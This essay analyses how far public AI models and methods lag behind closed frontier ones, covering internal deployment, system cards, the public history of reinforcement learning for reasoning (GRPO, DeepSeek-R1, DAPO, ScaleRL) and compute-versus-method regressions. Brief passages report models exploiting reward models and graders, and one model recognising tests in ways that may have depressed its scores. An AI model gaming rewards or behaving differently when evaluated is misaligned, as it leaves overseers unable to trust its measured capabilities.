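Safety testing accounts for part of the wait, but Delaney and Acharya argue that companies also have a growing commercial reason to wait. Once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its developer can use it to build the next model faster. Selling access gives rivals the same help, and that help grows as models get better at research. Delaney and Acharya therefore expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and think some important systems may never be released. As an early example, they cite Google, which in 2025 encouraged its engineers to use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data.

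The value of internal use isn't enough to support the argument, because a company can use a model internally and sell it at the same time. Holding the model back makes commercial sense only if the company would lose more by helping rivals than it would earn from sales. A rival with a nearly equal model would gain little from access, while one that is far behind would gain more but is less of a threat.

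Withholding a model could mean forgoing enormous sales. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since the general release of its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. A company that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. According to Bloomberg, GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

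So far the incentive to earn revenue from models seems stronger than the incentive to keep them internal. According to 董, OpenAI's chief scientist told *Time* in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could take a paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in OpenAI's own codebase and return the results, which used to take a researcher a week. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to keep this kind of model to themselves, but OpenAI released it within weeks. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for the ability to help improve AI systems.

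But OpenAI may have had a model at that level for some time. In the safety documentation that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach the threshold, which doesn't rule out an earlier internal one. A company can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that new restrictions make GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, even though the newer model did much better in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Most customers were therefore still waiting for those skills after the release.

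### What outsiders can find out

When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long and has a section of less than a page on the model's internal deployment. The GPT-6.2 card also has a section on internal deployment. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened GPT-6.2 Astra's internal use in its programming tool, Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Outsiders learn from these cards that employees used a model before its release, and under what controls, but they learn this only on release day, and the cards are little help in judging models that are still unreleased.

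Outside evaluators can see a model earlier if its developer gives them access, but their results are hard to combine into a single measure of how far ahead it is. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet thezvi notes that the security firm Irregular's results showed no improvement. In biology, GPT-6.2 Astra made little progress on OpenAI's tests but improved greatly on those of an outside group, Sequitur Research. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores on the biology tests. If that is right, even evaluators with full access could underestimate the model.

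Laws can cover models that a company has no plans to sell. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval between summaries is three months, which is most of the 114-day delay assumed for Mythos. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to provide more information about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. They also suggest that CAISI, which already tests models before release, could start testing earlier in development.

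Suppose a pause had begun on 5 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had been out for two days, and outsiders would have assumed it was OpenAI's best model. But the mathematics model was already working on its Navier–Stokes solution or had finished it, and OpenAI did not announce the result until 8 September. Some version of GPT-6.1 Astra presumably existed too, since OpenAI planned to launch it the following month. Anyone estimating the gap on 5 September would have started from the wrong model. A complete list of OpenAI's internal models would have corrected that mistake, but outsiders still would not have known how good each model was outside its best subject, or how much more work it needed.

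## How reinforcement learning for reasoning became public

The capability lag and the release delay both concern models. The method lag is harder to date because a technique usually becomes public in pieces. For example, OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024 and explained little about how it worked. Some of the necessary pieces had already been published, and DeepSeek was still publishing important settings in January 2026.

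### What was in print before o1

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's answers and a rule for adjusting the model based on those scores. The usual rule was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017. PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score of an answer from an unfinished version. The second network takes a lot of memory, and its predictions are especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later contradict or correct what it has already written.

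DeepSeek removed the second network in *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

DeepSeek tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains were useful but far smaller than the jump that came with o1.

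Two choices in that experiment look important in hindsight. A trained reward model scored the answers, so the model being trained could earn a high score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, often parts of words), which left little room to check a solution or start again. It later allowed 32 times as many, 32,768, when training its reasoning model.

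Cloutier and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown as public signs of where the company was heading. By mid-2024, they write, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, which means letting a model compute for longer on each question to improve its answers.

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. It also said that results improved both with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. OpenAI did not publish the update rule, the training problems or the scoring method, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users.

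Competitors could see from o1's scores that the approach was worth copying. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the September version of o1 solved 74.4% of problems and the older GPT-4o solved 9.3%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that the same result is possible, so they put much more effort into achieving it. Several laboratories followed o1 within months.

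A later DeepSeek experiment gives some evidence of how much the company needed from OpenAI. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an open-weight model from August 2024 that could not have seen any o1 output, with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model. So a public model from before o1 could learn to reason much better from its own attempts, although it remained far below o1.

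### One question, eight answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 alongside R1-Zero, a simpler model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the company's pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek used a fixed template to prompt R1-Zero to write its reasoning first and then its final answer. The model answered each question 16 times, with enough randomness that the attempts differed. A program compared final answers in mathematics with a reference answer and ran programming solutions on test cases. The model also received a small reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it had found that a model under large-scale training learns to exploit them.

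GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (If all eight answers follow the required format, the format reward raises every score equally and has no effect on the advantages.)

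A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight had been right, or all wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. But the answers came from the model as it was before the update, and they become a poor guide once the model has changed a lot. GRPO therefore limits how much each answer can contribute. Let ρ be the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. The training objective uses the smaller of these two numbers:

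ρ × A, and ρ × A with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

Clipping limits the benefit of changing an answer's probability. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a correct answer from the example contributes more as ρ rises to 1.2, where its contribution reaches 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08. Making it more likely than that brings no further benefit. For a wrong answer, the benefit of making it less likely ends when ρ falls to 0.8. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

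Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*. (The first version gave a final score of 71.0%.)

The model's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reflection that emerged without anyone teaching it. "Wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and it reports a jump in performance and response length at that point. Some of the reflection may therefore have appeared because the model had more room.

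### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. To make a product, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. The revised paper includes scores for the intermediate versions. For ArenaHard, in the last column, another AI model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Training behind it | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
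|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, starting from Dev1 | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 92.3 |

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were for reasoning. To collect them, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct attempts. The rest covered writing, factual questions and similar work.

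R1-Zero scored within two points of R1 in competition mathematics. The later training stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use and better at other tasks, including programming. Someone who wanted only the mathematical ability could have skipped most of the pipeline, and the part they needed was the easiest to describe in a paper.

### What DeepSeek published late

The first version of the paper contained the GRPO formula, the reward rules and the order of the stages. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. The first was scoring each step of the reasoning. This required the team to define a step and decide whether it was right, and it encouraged the model to exploit the scorer. The second was a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. This was difficult because a text can continue in an enormous number of ways. Reporting these failures was valuable because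 both ideas were popular at the time.

But the first version didn't give the learning rate, the value of ε, the number of answers per question or the number of training questions, and it didn't describe the training software. DeepSeek supplied these details in stages. In September 2025 *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* with long supplementary information, including a section on training details. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical points such as the kinds of training data. The January 2026 revision of the original paper includes similar details.

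One surprising late detail is that DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. This limits ρ to between −9 and 11, and the lower limit has no effect because a ratio of probabilities is always positive. So DeepSeek had almost switched clipping off. A reader of the 2025 paper would probably have tried something like 0.2. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial. If ε is too low, many tokens stop contributing to the training and the model gets worse, and if it is too high, training can become unstable.

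The formula is also ambiguous, because it compares the probabilities of whole answers in *DeepSeek-R1* but of single tokens in *DeepSeekMath*. The difference is large for long answers. If every token in a 10,000-token answer becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely, far above even DeepSeek's high limit. DeepSeek's remark about tokens suggests that it clipped them one by one, but readers have to infer this.

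The published figures for R1-Zero's training data are hard to reconcile. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Yet the revised paper lists only about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one listed, or DeepSeek may count passes differently.

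Outsiders also know little about what the base model had learned before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected the pre-training text from the web and acknowledges that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* adds that some of R1's ability could therefore come from sources other than reinforcement learning. The pre-training data ended in July 2024, so it can't have included answers from o1, but it may well have included some from GPT-4.

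### How other teams filled the gaps

The missing details made a measurable difference. DeepSeek had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, and reached 47% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps. In early 2025, Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the same model and reached only 30% with plain GRPO. They then changed the method until it reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. They published the result as DAPO in March 2025, together with the training code and data.

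*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes several differences between DAPO's objective and GRPO's. One is that DAPO sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately, so the upper one can be looser. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% benefits from an update only until it reaches 1.2%, which makes it hard for the model to learn an unusual but useful move. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, which is still much stricter than DeepSeek's 10 but eases the same restriction. They found this change ten months before DeepSeek gave its own value in its revised paper.

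DAPO also discards every question that the model answers correctly every time or wrongly every time. Such questions become common as the model improves. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct in 43% of cases (0.9 to the eighth power), and the model learns nothing from the computation used on them. DAPO keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with questions that have mixed results. Yu and colleagues added this change last in their tests, and it raised the score the most, from 42% to 50%.

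DAPO also gives every token in a group of answers the same weight. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula instead averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as each token in a 10,000-token answer. Under that formula, a long, rambling mistake gets only a weak correction per token.

Later work quickly adopted these changes. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO for its mathematics training but drops DeepSeek's format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration. *AgentMath* (2025) combines GRPO with DAPO's looser upper limit to train a model that uses tools to solve mathematics problems. Both omit the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. By late 2025, then, researchers had a working public method and were adapting it to their own purposes, no longer trying to reproduce DeepSeek's exact settings.

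DAPO still left open what would happen in a much larger run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that a model's score R during reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

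R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes to the method raise the ceiling, while others only get the model there sooner, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a short run. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours, at 40% against 30%, but behind after 50,000, at about 59% against 66%, so a team with only enough compute for the short run would choose the worse recipe.

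Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used the early part of a run to predict its performance at 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, though hours on different chips aren't strictly comparable. The study gave outsiders a way to judge a recipe before doing the full run, which DeepSeek's paper had not provided.

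A month later the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of models with the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage. Anyone can rerun the reinforcement learning from the same starting point or change one part and compare the results. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. However, its pipeline included distillation, so that efficiency came partly from the stronger models it learned from.

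### Long tasks with tools

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best when a program can check an answer almost instantly. By 2026 companies were selling agents that work for hours on a codebase or search through many documents, and R1's recipe doesn't transfer easily to those tasks.

DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering when training R1 because the tests took too long to run. As a result, R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, only about seven points more than the company's non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.

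R1-Zero's training took 198 hours. The model wrote its answers in batches of 8,192, and each batch took about 18 minutes, including the updates that followed. If each answer had been a software change that took ten minutes to test, DeepSeek would have needed about 4,500 machines running tests around the clock to keep up, in addition to the 512 chips it used for training.

According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), an early public method called SWE-RL based the reward on comparing the model's change with a human programmer's fix, instead of running the tests. The paper reports that the resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is fast, but it can penalise a correct solution that looks different from the human one.

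Training a model on real tasks requires environments. Each environment contains what the model needs for a task, such as files, tools and a starting request, and a way to judge the outcome. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Another team can use those numbers to estimate how much to build, but it still needs the environments, and each one can contain errors that a model will learn to exploit.

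Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that developers with less computing power will probably still have to set up their own environments and run the reinforcement learning themselves, even if they copy a stronger model's outputs, because a model learns to handle varied tasks largely through its own trial and error.

Many valuable tasks also have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training for this reason. For general requests it trained two reward models, one on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and another on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model was exploitable. In one experiment its reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 described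 having the model judge its own answers against written criteria instead. Another team can copy that idea, but it still has to find criteria that work after thousands of training steps.

Companies also publish little about their failed experiments. DeepSeek explained why its two abandoned approaches had failed but gave few measurements. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Much of that experimentation would be unnecessary if other companies' papers contained everything they needed. Some of it surely goes to new ideas, so it isn't an exact measure of what the papers leave out.

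Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek had to lower the randomness of R1's answers in the final stage because the model had started writing incoherent text. The ScaleRL study helps make large runs predictable, but a recipe that works on mathematics problems may still break down when a single attempt includes hundreds of actions and a tool sometimes fails.

Chinese developers have evidently solved enough of these problems to build good agents. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. But the developers released the weights without the environments and graders used to train the models.

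### How long each piece took

The table gives a lag only where both dates are known well enough. "Closed use" includes use inside DeepSeek before it published.

| Technique | First known closed use | First sufficient public recipe | Method lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Unknown | February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning with checked answers | By September 2024, o1-preview | January 2025, R1, for the main idea; March 2025, DAPO, with code and data | At least 4 months for the idea, at least 6 for the working recipe |
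| Looser upper clipping limit | By January 2025, R1 | March 2025, DAPO | At least 2 months |
| Predicting large reinforcement learning runs from small ones | Unknown | October 2025, ScaleRL | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools | Unknown | Partial: environments and graders are the hardest parts to obtain | Unknown |
| Rewards for work without a checkable answer | Unknown | Partial: published methods remain open to exploitation | Unknown |

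The six-month figure for the working recipe is a minimum because OpenAI must have used the technique before it released o1-preview. If OpenAI had a working version four months before that release, the lag was ten months. The figure also depends on what counts as a sufficient recipe. DAPO reproduced DeepSeek's result on a 32-billion-parameter model, not the full R1, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether o1's training resembled DAPO's or R1's.

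The unknown entries limit what we can learn from this case about other techniques. As with release delays, outsiders can date only what a company makes visible. OpenAI's reasoning models were obviously different from its earlier products, but a technique that makes training 20% cheaper doesn't show in the product. Averages based on famous breakthroughs could therefore understate the typical method lag.

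### A pause on three different dates

If a pause had stopped frontier training and publication on 13 September 2024, the day after o1-preview came out, a team working from public sources would have had GRPO, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B as a strong starting model, and OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works. Following *DeepSeekMath* as written would have raised the team's MATH score by a few points. To approach o1's performance, the team would have had to raise the length limit, replace the reward model with a simple check, and ignore the popular ideas that failed for DeepSeek.

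None of these steps is difficult once someone knows to take it, and the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the public ingredients were good enough for a large improvement. But finding the steps could have required a lot of computing power. When DeepSeek first tried the method on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve despite its size, but it specialised in mathematics. A well-equipped team would probably have succeeded within months, as DeepSeek did, while a team restricted to small models might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

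By February 2025 R1's weights were public, so anyone with enough chips could run a model at least as good as R1. A team without the weights would have had to work from DeepSeek's first paper, which left out some settings. Its results would probably have been close to Yu and colleagues' first attempt, which scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. Yu and colleagues closed the gap by March, so a pause that still allowed experiments of that size would have delayed other competent teams only briefly. If the pause had banned those experiments too, the gap could have lasted as long as the ban.

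A team starting in late 2026 would have DAPO's code, Olmo 3's data and checkpoints, the ScaleRL curves and most of DeepSeek's settings. Given enough computing power and a strong base model, it could build a model that matches or exceeds R1 at mathematics and competition programming with little guesswork. It could also estimate in advance how much a larger run would help.

For long tasks with tools, the same team would depend much more on downloaded weights, such as those of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. With only the published recipes, it would first need to build hundreds or thousands of environments, find graders that a model can't easily fool, and repeat many experiments whose results nobody published. No one has publicly tried to rebuild such a model from papers alone, so it is unknown how far below Kimi K3 the team would end up.

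## How much of the gap is method and how much is computing power

A team working only from published papers usually lacks chips as well as unpublished know-how. If closed models lead mainly because of chips, the public may already know nearly everything it needs, and published methods would produce much better models as soon as somebody ran them at frontier scale. If the lead comes mostly from unpublished methods, extra chips would help much less.

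### One regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's developer, release date and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

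ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Ten times the computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term is the "secret sauce", a lasting advantage of one company over others with the same computing power. The remainder covers everything else about a particular model.

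Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computation. Microsoft's term is 1.41, so its models did as well as small developers' models that used about 60 times as much computation. DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

In this study, the developer accounts for 14 to 18% of the differences in performance across the broad samples, and up to 34% when the major developers' models are split by size. Computing power accounts for 32% across all 809 models, and nearly half of the variation is unexplained.

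The second claim is that computation accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate uses only the top models. The best early model, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best late one, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold between them, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Progress shared across developers adds 0.7, and the difference between the two developers adds 0.3. The unexplained part of the score is 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2.

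Methods matter more away from the frontier. The computation a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But Mertens and colleagues count good data and stronger "teacher" models as part of secret sauce, so some of this reduction probably depends on someone having trained a larger model first.

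### Why 80 to 90% is too simple

The frontier figure explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but not why OpenAI was ahead of another developer on the same day, which is what we need to know to explain the gap. The developer terms address this more directly. OpenAI's is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the computation of a small developer and four to five times that of DeepSeek. But its standard error is 0.69, so the data are also compatible with OpenAI having no advantage. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the study are large, which makes it hard to separate each company's skill from the size of its training runs.

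The computation figures are also uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's figure, so the study uses a third party's estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the regression attributes 0.79 too much to scale and makes GPT-4.5's remainder look worse by the same amount. The remainder is very poor, which could be due to an overestimate or to GPT-4.5 being an inefficient model.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those third-party estimates and still found that scale dominates. The top late model is then DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 operations. This figure looks wrong. It matches 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts only those and gets about 3 × 10^24, roughly a twentieth as much.

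The correction changes the result for this pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, which is 1.8 above Llama 2 in log-odds. With the study's figure, computation accounts for 1.5 of that. With Epoch AI's, it accounts for about 0.5, and most of the rise has to come from better methods and data. (A full correction would also shift the regression's slope, so this is only a rough check.)

The result for GPT-4.5 also depends on the slope, which is 0.47 rather than 0.79 among the larger models of major developers. At 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in computing power predicts a rise of 1.7 in log-odds, about two-thirds of the actual rise. Computing power would still explain most of the rise, but methods could explain more of it than the 88% figure implies.

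What companies keep secret could also account for more than 18%. The developer term stays fixed over the whole period, so a trick that OpenAI found in 2024 would fall mostly in the remainder. The remainder is large even within one company. After allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile turn computation into performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Some of that difference is specialisation, and some may be luck or experiments that worked.

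The study's biggest omission is ten reasoning models, including o1, which it excludes because it has no data on how much computation they use while answering. When it adds them back, scale explains less of frontier progress but is still the largest factor. The data end just as developers were expanding reasoning training. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI used ten times as much computation on reasoning training for o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier. So the study is decent evidence about pre-training up to early 2025, but weak evidence about the closed methods that matter most now.

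### Measuring a method in chips

Researchers often express the value of a method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to rise to match the benefit of the better method:

compute-equivalent gain = computation with the old method / computation with the new method, for the same performance

A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the computation to reach the same result, so the benefit of an unpublished method can be compared with the benefit of having more chips.

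A University of Chicago team measured the gain from several public techniques in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). They trained small copies of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, recorded the final prediction error, and then checked how soon a model with an added technique reached the same error. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a gain of 1.84. Rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position, gave 1.87. FlashAttention, which mostly saves time by moving data around the chip more efficiently, gave 1.06. With all three, the model needed about 14,400 steps instead of 50,000, a gain of about 3.5.

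The gain of 3.5 applies to a model of about 50 million parameters. At 110 million, the same three techniques gave only 1.8. The runs also stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps the full-size model needs to finish learning. The same gain therefore shouldn't be assumed for a model thousands of times larger.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, presents these numbers alongside a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

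Small multipliers are easy to keep secret. On the slope of 0.79, a gain of 1.2 moves a model from 50% to about 51.6%, and nobody outside would notice. But several of them together can matter as much as a breakthrough. Suppose a company has five unpublished tricks worth 1.2 each and two worth 2:

1.2⁵ × 2² = 2.49 × 4 ≈ 10

With the same number of chips as its competitors, this company would get results that they would need ten times as many chips to match, and no single leak would erase much of its lead.

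The multiplication assumes that the tricks don't overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by combining several improvements. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Two techniques may fix the same weakness, leaving the second less to fix. The overlap was slight in the Chicago experiment, where the three gains multiply to 3.65 and the measured gain was 3.48. The seven invented tricks would be worth a bit under 5 instead of 10 if they overlapped as much as in the 2025 paper, and about 9 if they overlapped as little as in the Chicago experiment.

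Amodei's multipliers may also include work that an outsider would credit to chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then get back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5x gain, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same efficiency as before. Outsiders who combine Amodei's multipliers with the growth in chips would then count the same progress twice.

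A public team would still have to do this engineering to use its chips properly, and DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is. Its 2,048 chips had to pass data between experts, the parts of the network that handle different tokens. Epoch AI estimates that one of the several transfers involved could have taken 11 days of a 55-day run over the slower connections. DeepSeek overlapped the transfers with calculation and arranged for experts on nearby chips to work together, but still used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed.

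### Gains that small experiments miss

Some methods help more as models get larger, so their compute-equivalent gain isn't a single number. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token after another. The transformer's gain was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. By extending the curves, they estimate a gain of 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017 and several hundred times at those of 2023.

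The other example is the 2022 Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. It replaced an earlier rule based on smaller runs. The two rules give similar results at the scales where researchers had tested the earlier one but diverge at larger scales, so researchers saw little sign of the error in small experiments.

Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023. The many small improvements contributed little, which counts somewhat against the picture of seven secret tricks. But the experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the conclusion depends on extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also couldn't include unpublished techniques.

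A method can even look harmful in a small test. In the Chicago experiment, sparse attention, which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the 50-million-parameter model, meaning it nearly doubled the computation needed. At 110 million parameters the gain was 0.96, almost neutral. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse attention would help at larger scales, though they didn't have the money to check.

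A method could have a gain of 0.9 at 10^20 operations and become 1.5 times more valuable with each tenfold increase. A public laboratory testing it at 10^20 would conclude that it wastes computation and drop it, but at 10^26 its gain would be about ten (0.9 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 10.3). The method could be in a public paper for years without anyone outside the leading companies knowing that it was important. Many other published ideas do well only in small experiments, so part of what a closed company knows is which ones to ignore.

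The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers have. Not every discovery needs that much, and Barnett (2025) doubts that limits on computation alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But finding an idea takes less computing power than confirming that it still works at 10^26 operations.

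### o1 and R1

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, against 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which came out only 4.3 months earlier. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek reached about the same level with a tenth of the computation, which at first sight suggests that public methods can beat closed ones.

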